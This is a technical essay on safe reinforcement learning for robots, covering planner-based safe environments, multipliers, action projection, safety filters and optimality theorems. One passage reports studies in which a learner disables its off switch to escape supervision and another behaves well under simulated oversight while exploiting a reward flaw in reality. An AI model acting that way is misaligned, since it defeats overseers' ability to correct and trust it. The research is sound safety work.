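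If the robot starts outside the margin of every obstacle, the obstacle terms are initially zero. The remaining residuals are linear, so an undamped first round produces a straight line from the robot to the subgoal. If that line passes through a hazard zone, the obstacle terms become positive and the next rounds push the nearby waypoints outwards. A slight offset between the line and the obstacle's centre determines whether the path bends left or right. If the centre is exactly on the line, the push has no sideways component and can't bend the path around the obstacle.

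The solver therefore finds a good path near its current one, which may not be the best path overall. Bhardwaj, Boots and Mukadam (2019) show in *Differentiable Gaussian Process Motion Planning* that GPMP2, which solves a similar problem, can get stuck at a local minimum by trying to squeeze through a cluster of obstacles it should have gone around.

### A one-dimensional example

The multiplier determines how well the planner keeps its distance. To see how, leave out the start and smoothness terms and consider only the last waypoint, on a line with one obstacle. The subgoal is exactly on the obstacle and ε′ is 0.5 metres. If the waypoint is at distance d from the obstacle, it is also at distance d from the subgoal, so the planner minimizes

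$$d^2+\lambda\,(0.5-d)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2d = 2λ(0.5 − d), and therefore

$$d=\frac{0.5\,\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| λ | Distance from obstacle (m) | Shortfall from 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

No finite λ pushes the waypoint all the way out to the 0.5-metre margin. The penalty is quadratic, so its slope shrinks to zero as the waypoint approaches 0.5 metres, while the subgoal still pulls the waypoint inwards. The waypoint settles where the two balance, and the shortfall is smaller when the subgoal is further from the obstacle. At λ = 9, a subgoal 0.3 metres from the obstacle gives a shortfall of 0.02 metres instead of 0.05.

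The gap between ε′ and ε must be at least as large as this shortfall. Suppose the task requires a distance of 0.4 metres. Any λ of at least 4 then keeps the waypoint far enough away, but at λ = 4 it is exactly at the limit, and any sensing or tracking error could cause a violation. At λ = 9, the shortfall is half of the 0.1-metre gap, which leaves 0.05 metres for errors. If ε′ were equal to ε, the planned path would violate the distance requirement at every finite λ.

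This weakness comes partly from the software, Theseus, whose solvers apply constraints only softly, as weighted costs. Pineda and colleagues list this as a limitation and name augmented Lagrangian methods as one way to handle hard constraints. These methods add a second term, m(0.5 − d), whose slope does not vanish at the margin, and raise m after each solution by 2λ times the shortfall. With λ fixed at 9, the first solution is again 0.45 metres. This raises m to 0.9, which gives 0.495 metres, and one more round gives 0.4995 metres. The planner would then get within a millimetre of the full margin without a very large λ, but it would still have to solve for the path several times.

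### Fixed and adjusted multipliers

Yang and colleagues simplify the outer loop by using a single multiplier λ for all three constraints and updating it without gradient steps. At test time, the planner solves for a path and, if the path violates the obstacle constraint, raises λ and solves again until the path is feasible. They say this works because the obstacle cost is never negative. The gradient rule could never lower the multiplier on that cost either, as with a zero budget in a CMDP.

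In the one-dimensional example, the path would never become feasible if feasibility required the full 0.5 metres, so the planner needs either a small tolerance or a cap on λ in such cases. Yang and colleagues mention a cap, λ_max, but don't give its value or a tolerance, although how close a path may come to an obstacle depends on both.

λ stays fixed during training, so the planner solves for each path only once. Training requires about a million plans, and solving each one several times would add a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues also say that a fixed λ encourages exploration, which makes sense because the robot can then cut through the edges of hazard zones.

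A good fixed value is hard to choose because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found, GPMP2 needs different settings on different floor plans. A heavy obstacle weight is needed to send the path around a large cluster of obstacles, but with small obstacles scattered near the start and the goal, the same weight can produce long, winding paths, or even paths that don't begin and end where they should. The researchers trained a neural network to predict suitable weights from an image of the surroundings.

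They also found that a small change in the obstacle weight can send the path around the other side of an obstacle. In the SEMDP, a higher λ at test time may therefore move a path outwards by a few centimetres or switch the robot to a completely different route from the one the learner experienced.

Because all three constraints share one multiplier, raising λ to move the path away from an obstacle also increases the penalty for turning. Suppose a curved path clears the obstacle and reaches the subgoal with a smoothness penalty of 0.05, while a straight path stops safely 0.8 metres short. The curved path has a total of 0.05λ and the straight one has 0.8² = 0.64, so they tie at λ = 12.8. Above that value the straight path has the lower total, and the robot stops short of a subgoal it could have reached safely. In the original problem the curved path would be better, provided that δ_smooth is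 at least 0.05. Separate multipliers would avoid this because the planner could increase the obstacle penalty alone.

Yang tested the same kind of policy with an adjusted and a fixed λ on three pushing tasks. The adjusted λ eliminated violations on all three, which had averaged 0.02 to 0.23 time steps per episode with the fixed λ. It also lowered the reward on every task, with the largest drop, from 8.61 to 4.31, for an omnidirectional robot. Yang's explanation is that with a fixed λ the robot sometimes takes a shortcut through an unsafe region. The higher penalty for turning may also explain part of the difference, but neither the thesis nor the paper compares one multiplier with three.

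### When the robot is already too close

If the robot is less than ε′ from an obstacle, no value of λ can make the path feasible, because the path starts at the robot's position. The planner then skips the search and sets λ to λ_max. With ε′ at 0.5 metres, this happens before the robot breaks the task's own rule if ε is less than ε′.

A large λ moves the robot out of the margin because the obstacle cost adds up over all the waypoints. If the robot stays 0.3 metres from an obstacle, each of the 30 waypoints adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 1.2. If the path instead heads straight away from the obstacle with waypoints 0.1 metres apart, only the first two are inside the margin, and the total is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With λ at its maximum, this difference outweighs almost anything the robot could gain by moving towards the subgoal, so the learner's choice of subgoal has little effect until the robot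 is outside the margin.

In this situation, the planned path may not start exactly at the robot, because the starting position is also a soft constraint with the same multiplier. If only the starting-position and margin terms applied, the first waypoint would settle halfway between the robot and the edge of the margin, 0.4 metres from the obstacle, whatever the value of λ. This probably does little harm, since the robot never aims for a waypoint that close.

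### From path to motor commands

The tracking controller turns waypoints into motor commands. For most of the robots, it is a neural network that Yang and colleagues train by reinforcement learning to reach a target 0.2 to 0.4 metres away. The reward at each step is the decrease in the robot's distance to the target. The omnidirectional robot doesn't need this training because its actions are already changes in position.

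The controller accepts one target at a time, so a rule selects a waypoint from the path. At every motor step, the rule checks waypoints in order, starting with the current target (initially the first waypoint), and selects the first one at least 0.2 metres from the robot. If the waypoints are 0.1 metres apart on a straight line, the first target is the third waypoint, 0.2 metres away. Once the robot has moved 0.05 metres, that waypoint is only 0.15 metres away, so the fourth becomes the target. Because the search only moves forward, the robot doesn't return to waypoints it has already passed.

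Yang and colleagues chose 0.2 metres to match the average distance between waypoints. But a straight path to the farthest allowed subgoal is about 2.8 metres long, so 30 evenly spaced waypoints would be only about 0.1 metres apart, and the robot would always aim at least two waypoints ahead.

The planned velocities are used only to define smoothness, and the controller ignores them, so the path determines where the robot should go but not how fast. Only the planner handles obstacle avoidance. The controller was trained without obstacles, so it cannot correct for one if the robot drifts off the path.

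The safety argument relies on a path that stays in place, but the selection rule does not cover that path. No waypoint on it is 0.2 metres away, so the search reaches the end without finding a target. If the program then passes the last waypoint to the controller, the target is the robot's own position. That is outside the range of distances the controller trained on, so the robot may not stand still. A separate stop command would be more reliable.

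## How does this differ from putting the constraint on the policy?

A planner steers the robot the same way whether the designer counts it as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The difference appears in training, because a learning algorithm adjusts the policy and must learn about everything else from experience.

### Three places for safety

A CMDP puts safety in the training objective as a limit on expected cost. A designer can instead add a final layer to the policy that replaces each dangerous command with a safe one. The learning algorithm can then use the formula for this correction when it adjusts the policy.

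Both the SEMDP and a filtered MDP put safety in the environment. A filtered MDP keeps the original motor commands as actions but sends each one through a safety filter, which replaces unsafe commands. In both cases, the learner chooses freely among the actions and observes the results.

| | Training objective (CMDP) | Final layer of the policy | Environment (SEMDP, filtered MDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
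| What the learner optimizes | reward, within a budget on expected cost | reward, with the correction as part of the policy | reward alone, sometimes minus a penalty for corrections |
| What the designer must know beforehand | a cost signal and a budget | which actions are safe in each state, in a form with usable derivatives | for a filter, which actions are safe; for an SEMDP, the safety rule and roughly where the obstacles are |
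| Protection from the first training step | no | yes | yes, though the original SEMDP lets some violations through |
| Kind of guarantee | average cost, usually only after training | every step, if the safe set is correct | every step for a strict filter with a correct model; none for the original SEMDP |
| Computing cost | one pass through a network per action | a correction per action, plus its derivatives in training | a correction per action or a plan every few actions |

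A CMDP requires the least knowledge. Its cost signal could come from a person who presses a button whenever the robot is too rough, and nobody would have to write down what "too rough" means. The SEMDP needs the cost function in advance, which Yang and colleagues call a strong additional assumption. They argue that it loses little generality because avoiding obstacles is such a common safety requirement in robotics.

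Yang and colleagues also compared the SEMDP with Safety Layer, a correcting layer that has to learn the cost function. It took a million random steps to learn which actions raise the cost, and then corrected the commands of a SAC learner. On one of the pushing tasks, it did no better than the SEMDP on either reward or cost. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function. Safety Layer also looks only one step ahead, so its corrections come too late for a robot that needs several steps to brake.

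The SEMDP takes much longer to choose an action because it runs a planner. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 0.083 seconds per action, almost 500 times the 0.00017 seconds for CPO and two Lagrangian methods. Most of the SEMDP's time goes to the trajectory optimizer, which runs every ten steps and takes 0.76 seconds per plan. A simulator can be paused during planning, but a moving robot would have to stop or keep following its old path.

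### Projection in the environment or in the policy

The choice between the environment and the policy is easiest to study with a simple correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared the two for filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{\tilde a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\|\tilde a-a\|^2$$

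Here a is the action the learner proposes and Φ(s, a) is the action the robot executes. An action belongs to the safe set A_safe(s) only if the robot can stay safe from then on. Driving towards a wall too fast to brake is therefore unsafe even before the robot hits it. The paper assumes that the safe set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions, so there is exactly one nearest safe action.

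Safe-environment learning puts the projection in the transition function, so the learner's action is the proposal a, the next state follows P(s′ | s, Φ(s, a)), and the critic estimates the value of proposals, including unsafe ones. Safe-policy learning puts the projection in the policy, so the learner's action is Φ(s, a), the transition function is the original P, and the critic evaluates only safe actions.

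Both formulations have the same best achievable reward, because any behaviour possible in one can be reproduced in the other. In both, the network proposes an action based on the state, the projection turns it into a safe action, and executing that action gives a new state and a reward. Safe-environment learning treats the projection as part of the environment, while safe-policy learning treats it as part of the policy, so the same network produces the same behaviour in both. A safe-environment learner can also reproduce any safe policy by proposing that policy's actions, since the projection leaves safe actions unchanged.

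That result concerns the best policy, which a learner with continuous states and actions seldom finds. For one class of algorithms, Markgraf and colleagues prove that training is identical as well. The class includes A2C (advantage actor-critic), which chooses actions at random from a learned distribution and whose critic estimates the value V of states, not of actions. After each action, A2C computes

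$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

and makes the action more likely if a discounted sum of this and later δ's is positive. Suppose the learner proposes 3, the filter executes 1, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and both states have a value of 5. Then δ is 0.95, whichever of the two numbers one regards as the learner's action.

The only remaining possible difference is which action's probability A2C should raise, the proposed one or the projected one. The projected policy has no ordinary probability density, because projection moves every proposal above the limit to the limit itself. Markgraf and colleagues use an earlier result showing that the probability of the original proposal gives a correct gradient for the projected policy too. Two learners that start with the same network and the same random numbers therefore stay identical throughout training.

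Algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives a single action for each state, work differently. Their critic Q takes an action as input, and they improve the policy by following the slope of Q. With θ for the policy's parameters, the two gradients are

$$\text{safe environment:}\quad \nabla_\theta\pi(s)\,\nabla_a Q_{\text{env}}(s,a)$$

$$\text{safe policy:}\quad \nabla_\theta\pi(s)\,\nabla_a\Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\bar a} Q_{\text{pol}}(s,\bar a),\qquad \bar a=\Phi(s,a)$$

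If both critics were exact, Q_env(s, a) would equal Q_pol(s, Φ(s, a)), and the chain rule would make the two gradients equal. In practice both critics are neural networks with errors. The safe-environment critic has to learn the effect of the projection from data. The safe-policy version calculates that effect exactly, but is often no better.

### Action aliasing

Suppose actions up to 1 are safe and executing action a earns a reward of −(a − 0.6)², so the best action is 0.6.

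| Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.16 | 4 |

Proposals of 1.5 and 3 have the same result, although 1.5 is much closer to the best action. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A learner that proposes 3 would have to lower its proposal by more than 2 before the reward changed.

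In safe-environment learning, aliasing means that an accurate critic gives every proposal above 1 a value of −0.16, so its slope at 3 is zero and TD3 has no gradient to follow. In safe-policy learning, the critic's slope at the executed action of 1 is −0.8, so lowering that action towards 0.6 would increase its value. But changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 leaves the executed action at 1, so the derivative of the projection is zero. The policy gradient multiplies this derivative by the critic's slope, so it is also zero and the policy again does not change.

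With several action dimensions, the learner may lose only part of the gradient. If two speeds must each be at most 1, a proposal of (3, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.5), so the learner can still improve the second speed but gets no signal about the first. A proposal of (3, 2) becomes (1, 1), a corner of the safe set, and the gradient vanishes in both dimensions.

Errors in the critic can help a safe-environment learner. A neural network rarely learns a perfectly flat surface, and a slight downward tilt towards the safe set is enough to give the learner a gradient to follow. A safe-policy learner doesn't get this benefit, because the derivative of the projection is zero however inaccurate the critic is.

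A random policy can also get unstuck by sampling. If A2C draws proposals with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one in six is below 1, and the better of these earn more reward and pull the average down. If the average is 3, only about one in 30,000 is below 1, so the learner may be stuck for a very long time.

### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction, such as the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by a weight w. If the executed action is 1, the penalty is 0.25w for a proposal of 1.5 and 4w for a proposal of 3, so the learner gets more reward for proposing 1.5. However, the penalty changes the problem that the learner solves, and the designer has to choose w.

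This doesn't work for safe-policy learning as it stands, because a penalty in the reward would change the critic, but the gradient would still pass through the projection, whose derivative is zero. Earlier methods therefore add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls proposals towards the safe set, but the pull weakens as they approach. In the example, a small step might remove a fifth of the remaining distance each time, so the proposal would approach 1 without ever crossing it, and the robot would keep executing 1 even though 0.6 is better.

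Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, which estimates all the future penalties a proposal will bring. A safe action near the limit may lead to states where the learner's next proposals need correction, so this critic can have a slope inside the safe set as well. In their illustrations, the policy moved into the interior of the safe set with the second critic but stopped at the boundary with the simpler loss.

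They tested these variants on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each result comes from seven training runs. They tried each penalty variant at four values of w, with both TD3 and A2C. The table shows average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. The columns with remedies show the best result across the values of w, and the last column compares computing time without remedies.

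| Task | Environment, no remedy | Policy, no remedy | Environment, best penalty | Policy, best remedy | Time, policy relative to environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without remedies, the safe-environment version was clearly better on three tasks and about equal on the pendulum, and several safe-policy runs failed to converge. With remedies, the safe-policy version did as well or better. This comparison slightly favours the safe-policy version, because its column shows the best of eight combinations (two remedies at four weights), while the column for the penalized safe-environment version shows the best of four. Returns also varied widely between runs. The paper's statistical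 tests support the more modest claim that, on each task, at least one improved safe-policy version did as well as the penalized safe-environment version or better.

The extra computing time, 3 to 12 times as much, comes from differentiating the projection, and it was smallest where the projection problem was simplest. A penalty in the reward adds almost no computing time. Safe-environment learning therefore seems the sensible place to start for most projects, and the safe-policy version is worth trying if longer training is acceptable and small performance gains matter.

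Without remedies, A2C had identical returns under the two formulations on all four tasks, as expected from the proof. On the pendulum, a penalty raised A2C's average return from −177 to −25 and cut corrections from 170 per episode to fewer than one.

The navigation task showed the opposite result. The smallest penalty lowered A2C's return from −19.5 to −22.0, and the largest lowered it to −56.1. An obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is often right at the limit. A learner that chooses actions at random around that limit is penalized for many of them and has to give up reward to avoid the penalties. More surprisingly, corrections rose from 57 to 100 per episode. Perhaps the robot stopped making progress and spent whole episodes up against an obstacle, but this is not clear from the paper.

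### Training with a filter

A designer could also train without any protection and add the filter afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, examined the drawbacks of doing this. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor around a figure of eight whose outer edges lay just outside the permitted area. Their filter uses a model of the quadrotor to check whether a safe path would still exist after each command, and changes the command only as much as needed to keep one available. They combined the filter with a penalty of α times the squared correction, and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe path.

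The table shows average returns, out of a possible 250, with and without the filter at test time.

| Training | Filter on at test | Filter off at test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy trained without a filter lost about a tenth of its return when the filter was turned on, because it had not trained with the corrections. The policies trained with a filter had learned to work with it. At low penalties, their returns collapsed when the filter was removed. At α = 10, the average return held up without the filter, but every policy violated the constraints.

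Violations occurred in 0.22% of training steps with the filter and a penalty of α = 1, compared with 82.8% without either. The remaining violations occurred because the constraints were softened so that the filter could always find a solution. On a real quadrotor, the policy trained with the filter and α = 1 had an average return of 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for the policy trained without the filter or a penalty, over five flights each. A policy trained with a fixed penalty for violations but no filter did almost as well, with an average of 312.

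Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the learner needed fewer steps. It reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps and roughly half the computing time. It passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but this took about twice the computing time. On a slower, more detailed simulator, the filter added only about 15% to the time per step, so needing fewer steps would matter much more there, and more still on a real robot. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), training with a filter need not lower the final reward if the filter is permissive enough.

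An SEMDP learner depends on its planner even more than these policies depend on their filter, but nobody can switch the planner off by mistake, because the policy outputs a subgoal, which the motors cannot execute directly.

### Which results apply to subgoals

The argument that the optimal values are equal requires only that the correction be a fixed function of the current state and the learner's choice. The SEMDP planner meets this condition, so the best achievable reward is the same whether the planner is counted as part of the policy or part of the environment. But while a projection leaves every safe action available, the planner produces only smooth paths that keep a certain distance from obstacles, so the best SEMDP policy may be worse than the best safe policy.

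The proof of identical updates also doesn't depend on the form of the correction, so it would apply to an A2C learner that chooses subgoals. The published SEMDP, however, uses SAC, which samples its choices but has a critic that takes the choice as an input. Markgraf and colleagues leave SAC and PPO out of their theory because the derivations would be too long.

The exact description of aliasing assumes projection onto a convex set, but the floor around an obstacle is not convex. If a planner returns the nearest point outside a round hazard zone, all subgoals on the same line from the centre to the edge lead to the same point, so they are aliased. However, two subgoals just left and right of the centre lead to opposite sides of the zone. The critic would have to learn a sudden jump at the centre as well as flat stretches around it.

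The SEMDP planner also treats its constraints softly, so the path it plans still changes slightly with the subgoal where a projection's output would not change at all. In the one-dimensional example with a subgoal near an obstacle, the end of the path moves 1/(1 + λ) times as far as the subgoal. Moving the subgoal 0.3 metres further from the obstacle moves the end of the path by 0.03 metres at λ = 9 and by 0.003 metres at λ = 99, so a stricter planner comes closer to true aliasing.

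Subgoals can be aliased even on an empty floor, because the robot follows each path for only ten steps. For example, with subgoals 1.5 and 2 metres straight ahead and 30 evenly spaced waypoints on each path, the first waypoint at least 0.2 metres away is 0.207 metres ahead on both paths. The controller ignores the planned speeds, so the robot does almost the same thing in both cases. This is harmless in itself, since neither subgoal is better, but it makes the critic flat over much of the range of subgoals.

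It is unclear how much this slows SAC down. SAC gives the learner a bonus for varied choices, and on a flat stretch that bonus should spread the subgoals out until some reach a better region. A correction penalty would be easy to add, since the planner already calculates the squared distance between the end of the path and the subgoal. But pushing a box around hazards resembles the navigation task, where penalties helped least. A subgoal inside a hazard zone can also be a good way to send the robot to the zone's edge, and a penalty would discourage it.

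A safe-policy version of the SEMDP is possible in principle, because the planner's software supports differentiation. Its critic would have to evaluate paths instead of subgoals, and the gradient would be of little use where a small change in the subgoal moves the path to the other side of an obstacle. The factor of 3 to 12 in computing time is specific to the projections and software that Markgraf and colleagues used, so it is a poor guide to how long differentiating a 30-waypoint plan would take.

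### Whether the learner adapts to the planner

Counting a planner as part of the environment does not by itself make a learner take it into account. The result also depends on the algorithm and on which action it records. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified-action MDP, which adds one element to an ordinary MDP:

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

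This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP it equals π(a | s). A safety filter, a faulty motor, and a human who interrupts the robot all change it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the model to make clear that the learner chooses before it can observe the modification.

Langlois and Everitt assume that the learner records the executed action, and they find that common algorithms then behave differently:

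- Q-learning ignores modifications. It values each state by the best action there, as if it could always execute that action.
- Sarsa, which values the next state by the next action, ignores modifications if it uses the action that the policy proposes. If it uses the executed action, it allows for modifications in later steps but not in the current one.
- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, take every modification into account.

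Two small grid worlds show why neither behaviour is always better. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disables its off switch. In the other, the learner can pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves are random. The learner trained with Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, and the one trained with evolution strategies did the opposite. An algorithm that takes interference with its actions into account will avoid harmful interference, but it will also try to escape supervision.

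The designer can change this by recording the proposed action instead. The modification then becomes part of the transition function, and even Q-learning learns to account for it. With the filter that caps actions at 1, the learner would store a proposal of 3 with the result of executing 1, and so learn the effect of proposing 3.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the same choice for safety filters. Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data, such as PPO, have to store the proposed action. Algorithms that can learn from other data, such as SAC, may store either the proposed or the executed action. If only executed actions are stored and the filter is strict, unsafe actions never appear in the data, so the critic's values for them are guesses. If a guess is too high, the learner may keep proposing an action that it can never execute.

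The SEMDP records the subgoal rather than the executed commands, so SAC also learns the planner's effect. If a subgoal behind a hazard zone gets the robot only as far as the zone's edge, the critic gives that subgoal a low value, and the learner can pick one to the side instead. A learner that didn't account for the planner would keep choosing the blocked subgoal.

Recording the proposal is enough only if the modification depends on the learner's choice in the current state. In an example from Langlois and Everitt, it also depends on how the policy behaves in simulation. A supervisor simulates the policy and stops it in reality if it exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Evolution strategies learned a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The SEMDP planner responds only to the current state and subgoal, so this problem does not arise.

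But training can reward an SEMDP learner for exploiting weaknesses in its planner. If λ is fixed at 9 during training, placing a subgoal on top of an obstacle brings the robot three centimetres closer to the obstacle than placing it 0.3 metres away. If the box is close to a hazard, those three centimetres may earn reward, and the SEMDP has no cost term to penalise them. The learner could therefore learn to place subgoals deep inside hazard zones to pull the path inwards. Violations were rare in Yang's tests with a fixed multiplier, so any such effect was small on those tasks. To rule it out, a designer could make the planner's constraints hard during training as well, or subtract a penalty whenever the path enters the safety margin.

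## Does leaving safety to the planner cost performance?

Keeping a robot safe can lower its reward in two ways. The safety rule may forbid the most rewarding behaviour, as when the fastest route runs through a hazard zone, and every safe method loses that reward. The planner or filter that enforces the rule may also block behaviour that the rule allows, and only this extra loss is due to the planner or filter itself.

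Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an ideal filter causes no loss of performance. An SEMDP planner is not an ideal filter, and the proof helps identify what the planner gives up.

### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues start from a safety-critical MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with a set F of failure states that the robot must never enter:

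$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[s_t\notin F\ \text{for all } t\big]=1$$

The probability of failure has to be exactly zero, whereas a CMDP only limits an average. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow route, this zero-failure rule allows only the slow route, so the best safe reward is 6 instead of 8.

A robot outside the failure set F may still be unable to avoid entering it, for example if it is driving towards a wall too fast to stop in time. The paper therefore uses Ω\*, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action belongs to the safe set A_safe(s) if every state it could lead to from s is in Ω\*.

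A perfect filter φ has two properties in every state of Ω\*:

- Whatever the learner proposes, the executed action φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s).
- If the proposal a is already in A_safe(s), then φ(s, a) = a.

The filtered MDP has the same actions as the original, but both the physics and the reward depend on the executed action:

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

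The definition doesn't require the replacement to be the nearest safe action. A filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with an emergency stop is also perfect, as long as stopping is safe and every safe proposal passes unchanged.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. The physics, the reward and the filter must not change over time. There are also some technical conditions on the state and action spaces. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three results:

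- The robot stays in Ω\* throughout training, whatever policies the learner tries.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
- If a policy is within ε of the best reward in the filtered MDP, running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

The safety result follows from the definition of the filter, because the robot starts in Ω\* and each executed action keeps it there. The filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP, so existing convergence proofs apply to it if their other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.

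The proof of optimality compares the equations for the best achievable value in the two problems:

$$V_\phi(s)=\sup_{a\in A}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\phi(s')\big]\Big\}$$

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s)=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{safe}}(s')\big]\Big\}$$

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes exactly the values in A_safe(s), so both equations maximize over the same set. Each has exactly one bounded solution because γ is below 1, so the solutions are equal.

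Suppose a robot can brake, steer past a hazard, or cut the corner, and these are worth 5, 8 and 12. Cutting the corner is unsafe. A perfect filter replaces it with braking or steering, so the learner can get at most 8, the same as the best safe policy. If the filter also replaces steering with braking, the robot is just as safe, but the learner can get at most 5. An overly restrictive safe set may hurt performance, as Oh and colleagues warn.

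The theorem concerns the end result of learning and doesn't address how long learning takes. Action aliasing can slow a learner down without changing the best achievable reward. The convergence proofs that carry over include those for tabular Q-learning, but a large neural network may never reach the optimum, with or without a filter.

The result also covers only one learner in a fixed environment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to games between two robots, where each robot's safety depends on what the other does. If both have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe policies. This extension doesn't cover an opponent that breaks the safety rules.

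### Tests with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, using a simulated car with two driven wheels. In Goal, the car must reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall.

Two filters rely on a fallback policy that had learned to avoid failure. The value-based filter hands control to the fallback policy if a learned estimate of the car's ability to stay safe is too low. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated car nearly stops without a violation, since a stationary car is safe in these tasks.

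SAC was trained with each filter and compared against two baselines, CPO and a plain SAC learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than both baselines. On Goal, the two filtered learners earned nearly the same returns, and CPO earned much less until it had trained for far longer. On Circle, the learner with the rollout filter earned clearly more than the other three and learned faster. Even after extra training, CPO earned only about as much as plain SAC and the learner with the value-based filter.

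The theorem cannot explain the filtered learner's higher return on Circle. Plain SAC could have learned any safe policy that the filtered learner found, so its best achievable return was at least as high. The filter must have helped the learner find a good policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that it did so by removing attempts to go faster that ended at the wall.

The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the filters. The fallback policy trained for two million steps, 20 times the number used for Goal, and the violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same car and obstacles, so this training need not be repeated for each one. CPO also had a smaller network than SAC, with 64 units per layer instead of 256, so its low returns are weaker evidence than they appear.

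Neither task has a known best safe return, so these experiments can't measure how much reward a filter loses. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a simpler problem whose optimum is known. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward favours positions 2 units away. The table shows results for starting states from which the point can stay safe.

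| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Known optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a crude filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained with a crude filter, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The exact filter barely reduced performance, as the theorem predicts. The learned filter also performed nearly as well, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover it because it only approximates a perfect filter.

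The crude filter ignores the limit on acceleration and assumes the point can change speed instantly. In its standard form, the cautious setting caps the speed at half the distance to the edge. At a distance of 0.5 the cap is 0.25, although full braking could still stop the point from a speed of 1. Training through this filter gave a return about 10% worse than the optimum, varying by only about 0.01 between runs. More training would probably not have helped. The permissive setting beat the optimum only because the point broke the rule in every episode.

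### Which parts of the theorem cover the SEMDP

The convergence result also holds for the SEMDP. The planner is fixed during training, its output depends only on the current state and subgoal, and the rewards are bounded, so the learner is solving an ordinary MDP.

The safety result doesn't apply to the original design, because the fixed multiplier allows some violations during training. Yang and colleagues also change the multiplier at test time, but the theorem requires the same filter in training and in use.

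Even a flawless planner would not satisfy the optimality result. The proof needs every safe action to be the output of some proposal. In the SEMDP, each subgoal produces one plan, and many safe motions are not the plan for any subgoal. If the planner never causes a failure and both problems discount rewards in the same way, this leaves only an inequality:

$$V^*_{\text{SEMDP}}(s)\;\le\;V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

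The missing motions include passing an obstacle at a distance between ε and ε′. The robot also can't brush against a pillar, although the task allows this. The learner can't set the speed along a path, because the controller ignores the planned velocities.

The learner still has a lot of control over the route. If the planner would pass a hazard on the left but the right side is better, the learner can place a nearer subgoal on the right and choose another ten steps later. The performance loss is therefore largest where the best behaviour depends on precise distances or timing, and small on open floor.

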